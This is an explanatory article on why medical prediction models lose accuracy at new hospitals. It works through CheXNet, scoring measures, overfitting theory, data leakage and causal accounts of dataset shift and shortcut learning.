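# Why machine learning models in medicine fail outside their development setting: overfitting, underspecification and shortcut learning

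## How medical prediction models are built, tested and found to fail

A medical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or will suffer a certain outcome later. The facts may be a handful of measurements, such as age and blood pressure, or every pixel of an X-ray. In older models, a statistician picks the inputs and a regression estimates a weight for each. Deep learning leaves much more to the computer, which adjusts millions of numbers until the model reproduces the diagnoses in a large set of past cases.

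Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for the BMJ, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease. Doctors routinely use very few of them, partly because models are often less accurate on patients from another hospital, country or year. The literature offers four main explanations for this drop in accuracy: overfitting, underspecification, neglect of causal structure, and biases in the data that lead models to learn shortcuts. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know how a model is built and what its scores mean. The chest X-ray classifier CheXNet illustrates both.

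### From labelled images to a trained model

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) set out to detect pneumonia using ChestX-ray14, an archive of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had scanned the radiologists' written reports and labelled each image with up to 14 findings. The researchers treated images labelled with pneumonia as positive cases and all others as negative.

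Labels that software extracts from radiology reports are inexpensive to produce, but some are wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from another archive in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the labelling software detected the word and recorded the disease as present. A model can learn such errors, and testing it against labels from the same software will not expose them.

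The CheXNet team then divided the patients at random into three groups, so that no patient's images fell into more than one. The team used the training set (98,637 images) to adjust the network, the validation set (6,351 images) to choose between successive versions of it, and the test set (420 images) to calculate the final score. Medical statisticians, however, use "validation" to mean the final test. The 420 images are an internal test set because they come from new patients but from the same archive as the other two groups.

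CheXNet is a convolutional neural network, which processes an image through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that slide small filters across it. A later copy of the design had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. The computer shrinks an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through the network to obtain a probability of pneumonia, *p*. A loss function then measures how far that probability is from the correct answer. In its plain form, called cross-entropy loss, it equals −log *p* for an image with pneumonia and −log(1 − *p*) for an image without it. With natural logarithms, the loss for an image with pneumonia is 0.11 if the network gives a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. To train the network, the computer calculates the loss on a small batch of images (16 at a time for CheXNet), slightly changes every adjustable number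 in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

Rajpurkar and colleagues added weights:

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here *y* is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set and w₋ the share of positive ones. The loss is weighted because only 1,353 images in the archive, 1.2%, carry the pneumonia label, so a network that gave every patient a tiny probability would do well on the unweighted loss. At the archive's proportions, a mistake on a pneumonia image counts about 82 times as much as the same mistake on another image. The weights also raise the output that minimises the loss for a patient of average risk from 0.012 to 0.5. The outputs can still rank patients correctly by risk, but they are not estimates of that risk.

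Whenever the validation loss stopped falling, the team made the adjustments to the model's weights ten times smaller. The team kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The loss formula has no term for lungs, so the model can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, whether a white patch in the lower lobe or a letter in the corner of the film.

For the final test, four Stanford radiologists gave the 420 images new labels. CheXNet reached an F1 score of 0.435, against a radiologist average of 0.387. F1 combines the share of pneumonias found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct. It was an odd measure to choose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of the paper's criteria: that the correct probabilities get the best expected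 score, and that the measure separates statistical accuracy from the consequences of a wrong decision.

### What the scores measure

The most common measure in this literature is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Suppose a model gives three patients with pneumonia risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three patients without it risks of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives nine pairs. The model ranks eight of them correctly and misranks only the pair with risks of 0.3 and 0.5, so its AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

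A doctor must decide whether to act, so the model needs a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who score above it, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who score below it. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 gives a sensitivity of two thirds and a specificity of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the third pneumonia case but adds one false alarm, so sensitivity rises to 1 and specificity falls to two thirds.

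Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The six risks add up to 2.6 expected cases, close to the three that occurred. Dividing every risk by 100 would reduce the expected cases to 0.026, but the AUC would still be 0.89 because the order of the patients would not change. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If its risks were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for cancer surgery, and the AUC would be the same.

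ADNEX itself had a milder version of this problem. In a later group of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. At the usual 10% risk threshold, the model flagged 414 malignant tumours and missed 20 (sensitivity 95%), and it cleared 296 of the 460 benign ones (specificity 64%). The group also had 23% more cancers than the predicted risks implied. Statisticians can often correct this kind of underestimate by rescaling the predictions with data from local patients. Rescaling doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk, so it can't restore an AUC that has dropped.

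### The same classifier at other hospitals

An external test set holds cases from another hospital, population or period. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on such sets. After training on NIH images, the network had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH patients left out of training. The AUC clearly fell, to 0.695, on 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On images from an Indiana network of hospitals it was 0.725, which the researchers could not distinguish from the NIH result. This is weak evidence that the model worked as well in Indiana, because that set contained only 39 pneumonias and the 95% interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

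Calibration suffered more. A calibration slope of 1 means that observed frequencies rise in step with predicted risks. The NIH-trained model had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, so its predictions were far too bunched together, while a model trained at Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 on NIH patients, so its predictions were far too spread out. Neither figure is surprising, because the two sites differed in their patients, their machines and their working definition of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and images there were labelled positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

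Zech and colleagues argue that this is not ordinary overfitting. They stopped training when performance on a separate tuning set stopped improving, and they measured the internal score of 0.750 on held-out patients.

Performance does not always drop outside the development setting. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) compares models trained on four public archives. On images from CheXpert, a Stanford archive, the model trained on ChestX-ray14 had a mean AUC 0.12 lower than the model trained on CheXpert itself. The model trained on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, was only 0.04 lower. *CheXpedition* (2020) reports that models trained on CheXpert generalized to another institution without retraining.

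Many models are never tested externally. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery, found that 15 of 45 studies included a strict test using data from a later period or another centre, or one carried out by independent investigators. Nine of the 45 explicitly analysed calibration.

A model most clearly fails when it loses accuracy or calibration on the patients it was meant for. How large the loss must be to count as failure is a matter of judgement. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods, and they object to calling any model "validated" because one study cannot settle whether it works. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC value is enough by itself to make a model useful.

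A model can also make correct predictions by relying on a feature that some later patients won't have, and this failure is harder to detect. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images with that label show the tube. A network could score well by detecting tubes, and it might even pass an external test, because other hospitals use tubes too. But as Zech and colleagues point out, the same network could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no tube yet.

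### Four explanations

In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) write that internal testing detects overfitting, while external testing shows whether a model works outside its development setting. Of the four explanations for failure, an internal test set helps detect only overfitting.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Does the internal test set reveal it? | Would more data from the same source cure it? |
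|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The model fits chance features of its particular sample | Yes, if the test cases played no part in development and there are enough of them | Largely |
| Underspecification | Training can return many models that do equally well internally and behave differently elsewhere | No: their scores are the same | Not reliably: the source may lack the cases that would tell the models apart |
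| Neglect of causal structure | The model relies on an association that arose from how doctors selected, treated or recorded patients, and that breaks in use | No: the association holds in the test set too | No: even the best predictor for that source would use it |
| Dataset bias that invites shortcuts | A scanner, text marker or body position happens to predict the label | No: the test set has the same bias | No, if the new data repeat the bias |

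The evidence on overfitting is strong. Collins and colleagues took repeated samples from a large trauma trial and found that the gap between a model's apparent and real performance shrank towards zero as the samples grew.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the main source on underspecification, which it distinguishes from failures caused by the causal structure of the data. In its experiments, models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, failed in different ways. They should have failed in the same way if the structure of the data were the whole problem. The paper uses surgical ink as an example of a structural failure. Dermatologists draw around moles that worry them, so ink predicts cancer in archived photographs, and a model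 that ignored it would score worse on them. The ink would be absent if the model were used before a dermatologist had judged the mole.

The last two rows overlap, and the ink could belong in either. The causal account covers how an association arose and whether it will hold in a new setting, while the dataset-bias account identifies the particular scanner or marking responsible for it. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, name patient positioning and text annotations as typical shortcuts in chest X-rays, and warn that adding data does not necessarily help.

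A single failure can have several causes. A model trained on a small archive from a biased source can overfit and also learn a shortcut, and the random seed may determine which shortcut it learns. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) makes a similar point about shortcuts, changes in the mix of patients and inconsistent labels, which can all lower the same model's score at a new hospital. Changes in patient mix and inconsistent labels are not in the table, but they probably account for part of what happened at Mount Sinai. A change in prevalence alone harms calibration but does not change the AUC, as long as the diseased and the healthy images each look the same as before.

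Almost all of these conditions were present in early 2020. X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were scarce, and Rafferty and Rajan list one such collection, COVID-CXR, among the sets of fewer than 1,000 images. Other X-rays were plentiful, with 377,110 in MIMIC-CXR, 224,316 in CheXpert, 160,868 in the Spanish archive PadChest and 112,120 in ChestX-ray14, none of them taken after 2017. The quick way to build a detector was to take positive cases from a small new collection and negative ones from a big old archive. Rafferty and Rajan showed how easily a network can tell archives apart by training one to identify which of those four an image came from. It recognised about 90% of the CheXpert images and practically all of the others, where guessing would give 25%. Researchers were also under pressure to publish, which Collins and colleagues name among the reasons why prediction models multiply;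 they count more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 alone. According to Selby and colleagues' summary, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading the images.

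## Statistical theory: how overfitting and data leakage inflate test scores

Every sample of patients contains coincidences. Among 200 people in a stroke study, those born in March may have had more strokes than the rest. A model fitted to these 200 will give some weight to a March birthday, which improves its score on them and worsens its predictions for everyone else. Statisticians define optimism as the model's apparent performance, measured on the data used to fit it, minus its true performance on new patients from the same source. Of the four explanations, overfitting has the most complete mathematical theory, and readers can work through much of it by hand.

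### What determines optimism

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and its error is the average squared difference between prediction and reading. The apparent error comes from the readings that the analyst used to fit the model. Now imagine measuring the same *N* people again and scoring the model on the new readings. On average, the new error is larger than the apparent one by

ω = (2/N) · Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

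Here yᵢ is person *i*'s original reading and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that person. The covariance measures how much the prediction moves with the reading when chance raises or lowers it. If the model predicts the average of 100 people, a reading that is 10 points too high raises the prediction by 0.1. With a very flexible model, the prediction might rise by 9. That model will look accurate against the original readings because its predictions reproduce much of their error.

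For a linear regression with *d* weights, the covariances add up to dσ², where σ² is the variance of the chance variation in the readings. The formula becomes

ω = 2dσ²/N

Optimism is therefore proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of patients. If σ² = 1 and the true relationship is linear, a model with 10 weights fitted to 100 patients has an average apparent error of 0.9 and an average error of 1.1 on new readings. With 50 weights, the figures are 0.5 and 1.5, so the larger model looks much better but predicts worse. With 10 weights and 1,000 patients, the gap is only 0.02.

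The second formula holds only if the analyst chose the *d* predictors without looking at the outcomes. If the analyst searches through 100 measurements and keeps the 10 that fit best, the final equation has 10 weights, but its optimism is greater than the formula gives for 10 because the search also used the outcomes. The same applies to any other choice the analyst makes after seeing how well it works, such as an age cut-off or the number of layers in a network.

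### How many patients a model needs

Researchers have long followed a rule of thumb that calls for at least 10 events (patients with the outcome) for every predictor they consider. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, trace the rule to simulations from the 1990s that dealt more with estimating each predictor's effect than with the accuracy of the predicted risks. Other statisticians have since proposed fewer than 10 events per predictor, or 15, 20 or even 50.

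Riley and colleagues replace the rule with four calculations and use the largest sample size that results. They count weights rather than variables, since tumour grade with three levels needs two weights, and they include weights for candidate variables that the analyst later dropped. One calculation gives the number of patients needed to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, which is 385 if half of them have the outcome and 139 if a tenth do. Another gives the number needed to limit the average error in the predicted risks, which is 461 for an error of 0.05 with 10 candidate weights and an outcome in 30% of patients.

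The calculation aimed at overfitting itself starts from the fact that an overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme: too close to 1 for patients at high risk and too close to 0 for patients at low risk. An analyst can pull them back towards the average by multiplying the weights by a shrinkage factor *S* below 1. Riley and colleagues want a sample large enough that *S* is at least 0.9. The number of patients is then

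n = P / ((S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S))

where *P* is the number of candidate weights and R² (in the Cox–Snell version) measures how well the analyst expects the model to fit. With 20 candidate weights and an R² of 0.1, the answer is 1,698 patients. If 30% of them have the outcome, that is 25.5 events per weight. The old rule would have accepted 667 patients. Solving the same formula for *S* at that size gives about 0.78, so the weights would be over a quarter too large.

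The remaining calculation limits the optimism in the model's overall fit. In the paper's example, where 5% of patients have the outcome, limiting that optimism to 0.05 requires 1,079 patients. Rare outcomes generally require more patients because they lower the maximum possible Cox–Snell R², and a lower R² raises the number required. When 1% of patients have the outcome, even a perfect model cannot have an R² above 0.11.

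Riley and colleagues warn that shrinking a model's weights to compensate for having too few patients is least reliable when the need for shrinkage is greatest. The analyst has to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset, and if the model looks excellent by chance, the estimate will usually be too small.

They also advise against the standard machine learning practice of setting part of a dataset aside for testing. They prefer to build the model on all the patients and estimate its optimism by resampling. In the bootstrap, the analyst draws new samples from the original patients with replacement, rebuilds the model on each, and compares each rebuilt model's score on its own sample with its score on the original patients. The two approaches suit datasets of different sizes. Setting aside a test set from an archive of 100,000 X-rays leaves enough data to build the model,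 but holding out 100 patients from a study of 300 leads to a worse model and a very imprecise score.

### Choosing predictors before splitting the data

Cross-validation is a compromise between these approaches. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each model is then tested only on cases that were not used to build it, as long as the analyst repeats every step of model-building in each round.

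A standard textbook simulation shows that cross-validation can greatly underestimate error when the test samples have already been used to select features. The simulated data consist of 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 random measurements per sample that are unrelated to class, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. The first step is to select the 100 measurements that correlate best with class across all 50 samples. The second is to cross-validate a classifier that gives each test sample the class of the most similar training sample. Over 50 repetitions, the average cross-validated error rate was 3%.

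The test score is inflated because the analyst chose the measurements before separating the training and test samples. With 50 samples, a chance correlation of 0.3 with the class is unusual for any one measurement, but many of 5,000 measurements will reach it, and the analyst kept the 100 with the strongest correlations. Those correlations also hold in the test samples, because the test samples helped to choose them. In the textbook's example, the chosen measurements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the class in 10 samples set aside at random, where a proper test would give about zero. Choosing the 100 measurements again in each round, from the training samples alone, removes the effect. An analyst may still discard measurements in advance if the choice ignores the class, for instance by keeping the 1,000 that vary most.

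Cross-validation works even in extreme conditions if the analyst does it properly. A companion simulation used 20 samples and 500 random measurements, and its classifier was a single cut-off on the best measurement. Some measurement always splits 20 samples well by luck. But when the computer chose the measurement and cut-off again in every round of cross-validation, the average error rate was about 50%, as it should be for random measurements.

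Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, report that researchers made this mistake in some studies that diagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans, selecting features on the full dataset before cross-validating.

### Twenty models and one test set

Using the same test set to compare many models can also inflate the reported score. Suppose a team trains 20 models that would each be right for 80% of patients in the long run, tests them all on the same 100 cases, and reports the highest score. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The team will therefore report about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%, even though the chosen model is no better than the other 19.

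If the models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, as models trained on the same images usually do, their scores are correlated and the best score is less inflated. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain, and the best model then scores about 83.7%. A larger test set also reduces the gain. With independent errors, the best of the 20 models would score about 82.4% on 1,000 cases and about 80.7% on 10,000.

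If a team settles on a single model before testing it, a small test set makes the score imprecise, but as likely to be too low as too high. The score is biased upward when the team chooses the best of several models on the same cases that supply the published score. This bias can look like a failure to generalize. If the team takes its 87.5% model to another hospital with identical patients and equipment, it should expect to see 80%, and it may well attribute the drop to the hospital. Small external test sets add to the confusion, and Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

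A researcher who repeatedly adjusts one model after looking at its cross-validated score is making the same kind of selection, even without setting out to train 20 models. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer" and cite a demonstration in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on randomly generated data. The same calculation applies to a whole field if 20 groups each test one model on the same public archive and journals publish the best result.

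Competitions can be used to measure the problem because the organisers keep a second test set hidden. On the prediction contest website Kaggle, entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but a private leaderboard based on other cases decides the winner. Varoquaux and Cheplygina analysed eight Kaggle contests in medical imaging. They compared the spread of the differences between public and private scores, which they call evaluation noise, with the gap between the winner and the model at the edge of the top 10%. In five contests, including ones on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the skull, the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, where entrants had to outline collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the gap. Only the contests on COVID-19 abnormalities and on outlining nerves had a gap larger than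 the noise.

These results concern the ranking of the best entries. Those entries could all still be useful, and the results are little guide to how any of them would do at another hospital. But they undermine papers whose main claim is an improvement of a point or two over the previous best, particularly since few researchers check whether their results could be due to chance. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey in which only 6% of contests on outlining structures in medical images included any such check. They recommend test sets of at least several hundred cases, preferably thousands.

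Their other evidence on sample size comes from 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages from brain images. Studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. Luck and selective publication would produce this pattern, because small studies are more likely to get very high scores by chance, and high scores are more likely to be published. However, large cohorts also include a wider range of patients, who are harder to classify, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

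### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during development that it would not have for a new patient. A larger dataset reduces overfitting to coincidences but does not necessarily reduce leakage, because ten times as many records prepared in the same way can leak just as much.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) groups eight types of leakage into three classes: researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, give the model a predictor it should not have, or test it on cases that don't represent the population their claim is about. The medical examples below come mainly from the paper and from the running list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain at Princeton. The examples of copied cases and of test data older than the training data are illustrations.

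| Class | Type | Medical instance |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | 27 of 71 papers in a 2012 review of medical research |
| | Preparing the data before splitting them | Analysts copy rare disease cases to balance the classes, then split, so that copies of one case land on both sides |
| | Choosing predictors before splitting the data | 48 of 71 papers in a 2019 review of clinical epidemiology |
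| | Duplicates | Duplicate data on both sides of the split in dermatology |
| A predictor the model should not have | Illegitimate predictor | Use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Test cases that don't represent the target population | Test data older than the training data | A sepsis model that learns from 2022 records and predicts cases from 2020 |
| | Dependence between training and test cases | Different images of the same patient on both sides, in a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue slides |
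| | Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism diagnosis that left out the borderline cases |

Researchers can easily put the same patient in both the training and test sets by accident. Suppose each patient in an archive has four scans, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the scans to training. For any scan in the test set, the chance that the patient's other three scans are all in the test set too is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So about 99% of the test scans come from patients who also have labelled scans in the training set. The network can score well by recognising these patients, which doesn't help with new ones. Dividing the data by patient, as CheXNet did, prevents this. Duplicate images have a similar effect and are harder to notice when researchers merge several public collections, as many did for COVID-19.

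The blood-pressure drugs are a predictor recorded after the diagnosis. Doctors prescribe them to patients already diagnosed with high blood pressure, so an undiagnosed patient won't be taking them for it, and nobody needs the prediction for a patient who is. No statistical test can identify such a variable, because whether it is legitimate depends on when and why the doctor will use the model. For example, the same prescription would be a reasonable predictor of a future stroke.

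Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented such errors, covering 17 fields and 294 affected studies. Leakage appeared in all 22. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. One medical entry, a 2022 review of radiology, found pitfalls in 39 of 50 papers. The total doesn't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found errors rather than a random sample of research, and 156 of the 648 studies come from a single review of legal prediction. The reviews will also have missed cases, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

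Leakage does not necessarily make a study's conclusions wrong. Measuring its effect requires removing it and rerunning the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression by a wide margin. After the corrections, the complex models were not substantively better. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. In medicine, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, describes leakage in a prominent oncology paper in *Nature* that came to light only after the paper had gathered more than 600 citations.

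The third class makes the definition of leakage very broad. Kapoor and Narayanan place the results of Zech and colleagues in it, on the grounds that a test at one hospital does not represent patients at others. On that reading, leakage covers most of what other researchers call dataset bias, and nearly any external failure could count. The definition makes sense for judging claims, since "this model detects pneumonia" is a broader claim than "this model detects pneumonia in NIH patients". It is less useful for finding causes. Deleting duplicates or splitting by patient will correct the internal score, but no split of a single hospital's data will show how the model performs elsewhere.

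### Why very large networks need not overfit

When trained on genuine labels, a network as large as CheXNet can fit its training set perfectly and still do well on new images from the same source, even though the formulas for regression call for far more data. CheXNet had nearly 7 million adjustable numbers, about 70 for every training image. Riley and colleagues' calculation came to 85 patients per weight in the example with 20 candidate weights, and at that rate CheXNet would have needed some 590 million patients. Networks of this size can also reproduce the labels of their training images exactly after an experimenter has shuffled the labels so that there is nothing to learn.

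Linear regression gives a partial explanation. Once there are more weights than patients, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and what matters is which one the computer returns. If training starts with every weight at zero and proceeds in small steps, it arrives at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose there are *N* patients, *d* independent inputs with a variance of 1, and chance variation in the outcomes that also has a variance of 1. The extra error on new patients that comes from fitting this chance variation is, on average,

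d / (N − d − 1) when d is below N − 1

N / (d − N − 1) when d is above N + 1

For 100 patients, this error is 0.11 with 10 weights, 10 with 90 weights and about 11 with 110 weights. It then falls to 0.11 with 1,000 weights and 0.01 with 10,000. Near 100 weights, the model can only just fit every patient, and doing so requires huge weights. With 10,000, the model spreads each patient's chance variation across so many weights that its effects nearly cancel out in predictions for new patients.

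Larger models are not always better. In the same idealised setting, the solution with 1,000 weights captures, on average, only a tenth of the real relationship, so it predicts poorly for a different reason. A model that fits its data perfectly does well on new cases only if the real relationship lies in a few strong patterns in the inputs and many weak patterns remain to absorb the noise. Photographs and X-rays seem to have this structure, although the theory for deep networks is far from complete. A large network trained on a few hundred scans can still overfit badly.

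A perfect score on the training set is therefore uninformative. If a network makes no errors on its training images and 8% errors on the internal test set, its optimism is 8 points, but it may still be an excellent classifier for that hospital. If the test patients were separate from the training patients and the team used them only once, the 8% is a fair estimate, subject to sampling error, and overfitting cannot explain why the error rate is 20% at another hospital. The same reasoning applies to the rebuilt CheXNet's drop in AUC at Mount Sinai, since fitting the peculiarities of individual training patients would have lowered its score on held-out NIH patients too.

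Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, found a possible example of another cause. They trained a network on about 2 million microscope images of skin cells to recognise spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the motor nerves. The cells came from 12 people with the disease and 15 without it. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers held out all the images from one affected and one healthy person, so the network could not succeed by recognising an individual. It did better than chance in 11 rounds. The exception was the only round in which both people's cells came from the same laboratory. The network may have learned to tell the laboratories apart, which would have helped in every other round. A single round is weak evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that those two people may simply have been unusual. But if the network did rely on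 differences between laboratories, splitting the data correctly by person did not prevent it from doing so in the other 11 rounds.

Some researchers also call this overfitting. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for models that rely on stain colour or other traces of where a tissue slide came from. It also cites a test of nine foundation models, large networks trained on vast numbers of unlabelled slides, in which the institution that supplied the tissue could readily be identified from every model's output. A diagnosis built on such a model would not necessarily use this information. But training on so many slides had not removed it, and adding more from the same institutions would be unlikely to do so, although it would reduce overfitting in the statistician's sense.

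## Causal theory: how the way data are collected creates shortcuts

Traces of a hospital or laboratory in an image can become a shortcut only if they correlate with the diagnosis. Recognising the scanner helps a network a great deal if one scanner is in an intensive care unit and another is in a screening clinic, but not if every scanner serves the same mix of patients. Whether such traces predict the label depends on how patients reached each hospital, which machine staff used and who recorded the diagnosis, and the pixels alone don't contain those facts. Researchers can set out these facts in a causal diagram to work out which associations they create and which of those will hold elsewhere.

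### Disease, image, hospital and label

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that changing the first variable would change the second. A simple X-ray archive needs four variables (disease, image, hospital and label) and, to begin with, three arrows:

- disease → image, because pneumonia turns part of the lung white on the film
- disease → label, because a laboratory test confirms the infection
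- hospital → image, because machines, exposure settings and lettering differ between hospitals

With only these arrows, the lettering on a film is unrelated to the disease. Suppose researchers merge the archives of two hospitals, and half the patients at the first have pneumonia but very few at the second do. The diagram then needs another arrow, hospital → disease, as shorthand for sicker patients going to the first hospital. This opens a path from the lettering to the label: lettering ← hospital → disease → label. The lettering has no effect on the disease, but it predicts the label because both depend on the hospital, which is a confounder.

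Two variables are associated if they share a cause or if one causes the other through a third. The association disappears among cases with the same value of the shared cause or intermediate variable, so the lettering no longer predicts pneumonia within either hospital. Two causes of a common effect, however, can be unrelated in the population and become associated among patients selected by that effect.

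An image can be a cause of its label or an effect of it. To tell which, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A biopsy result would not have changed, so they call predicting it anticausal, meaning that the model infers a cause from its effect. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" would have changed, because the dermatologist reached it by looking at the image. A model trained on such verdicts copies the dermatologist's habits as well as their skill. Labels taken from radiology reports, like those in the NIH archive, fall in between, because the radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the patient's blood results.

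### Five kinds of shift

Castro and colleagues sort distribution shifts into five kinds, using the causal direction between image and label. They assign population and annotation shift to tasks where the image causes the label, and prevalence and manifestation shift to tasks where the disease causes the image. Acquisition shift can occur in both.

| Shift | What changes | Example | What a correction needs |
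|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The mix of patients, while the relation between image and label stays the same | Mostly older patients in development, all ages in use | Often nothing, if the training data cover the new patients |
| Prevalence | The share of patients with the disease | A referral hospital instead of a screening clinic | The new prevalence, for instance from an epidemiological study |
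| Acquisition | The way anatomy becomes an image | A 3-tesla research scanner in development, 1.5-tesla scanners in clinics | Knowledge of the machines and protocols, to standardise resolution and brightness |
| Annotation | The criteria for the label | Senior radiologists at one centre, trainees at another | New labels to a common standard, for at least some of the cases |
| Manifestation | The way the disease appears in the body | Patients who arrive at a later stage of the disease | Strong assumptions about how the appearance differs |

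Prevalence shift is the easiest to correct. At the NIH, 1.2% of images carry the pneumonia label. If a model that is well calibrated there gives a patient a risk of 5%, the patient's odds are 0.053. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images carry the label, the overall odds are about 43 times as high. Multiplying the patient's odds by this ratio gives about 2.25, or a risk of 69%. The correction is exact if diseased patients' images look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients' images do too. But the two sites also differed in their machines (an acquisition shift) and in their definition of pneumonia (an annotation shift), so the corrected risk would still be wrong, and the size of the error couldn't be calculated from the prevalence alone.

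Population shift is often harmless. If a model is equally accurate on scans of 40-year-olds and 70-year-olds, it will remain so when the proportions of the two groups change. A model too simple to fit both groups will fit the one more common in the training data better, but an analyst can retrain it with more weight on the kinds of image that are common in the new setting. Reweighting does not help with kinds of patient who were absent from the training data.

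### Selection bias

Shifts are differences between two settings, but selection bias can arise within one, when the cases come from the right population but some process determines which of them enter the training set. If staff discard blurred images regardless of diagnosis, the relation between image and label stays the same, although the model won't have trained on blurred images. If researchers select cases by diagnosis, for example to get equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, they create a prevalence shift and can correct for it in the same way.

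Selection that depends on both image and diagnosis can create an association between features that are unrelated in the population. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have pneumonia and 100 have a pacemaker, which is visible on an X-ray. The two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. If a hospital archive includes only people with at least one of the two, it includes 190 people. The 90 without a pacemaker must all have pneumonia to be included, but only 10 of the 100 with a pacemaker have it. A network that predicted pneumonia only when there was no pacemaker would be right for 180 of the 190 people in the archive, or 95%, but for only 18% of the full population.

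Real selection processes are rarely so simple. Dermatologists, for instance, order a biopsy only if a mole looks suspicious, so an archive of moles with biopsy results does not represent moles in general. Castro and colleagues explain that to correct for this kind of selection, a researcher must usually know how it worked and have measured the other variables involved.

### Identical data, opposite remedies

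Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, apply this reasoning to groups of patients within a single dataset. They divide an image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known:

P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

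The paper mainly addresses fairness between groups defined by race, sex or age, but its definition also covers patients at different hospitals, whose images carry traces of scanner settings. The equation fails if the group affects how common the disease is, how it looks or how staff label it.

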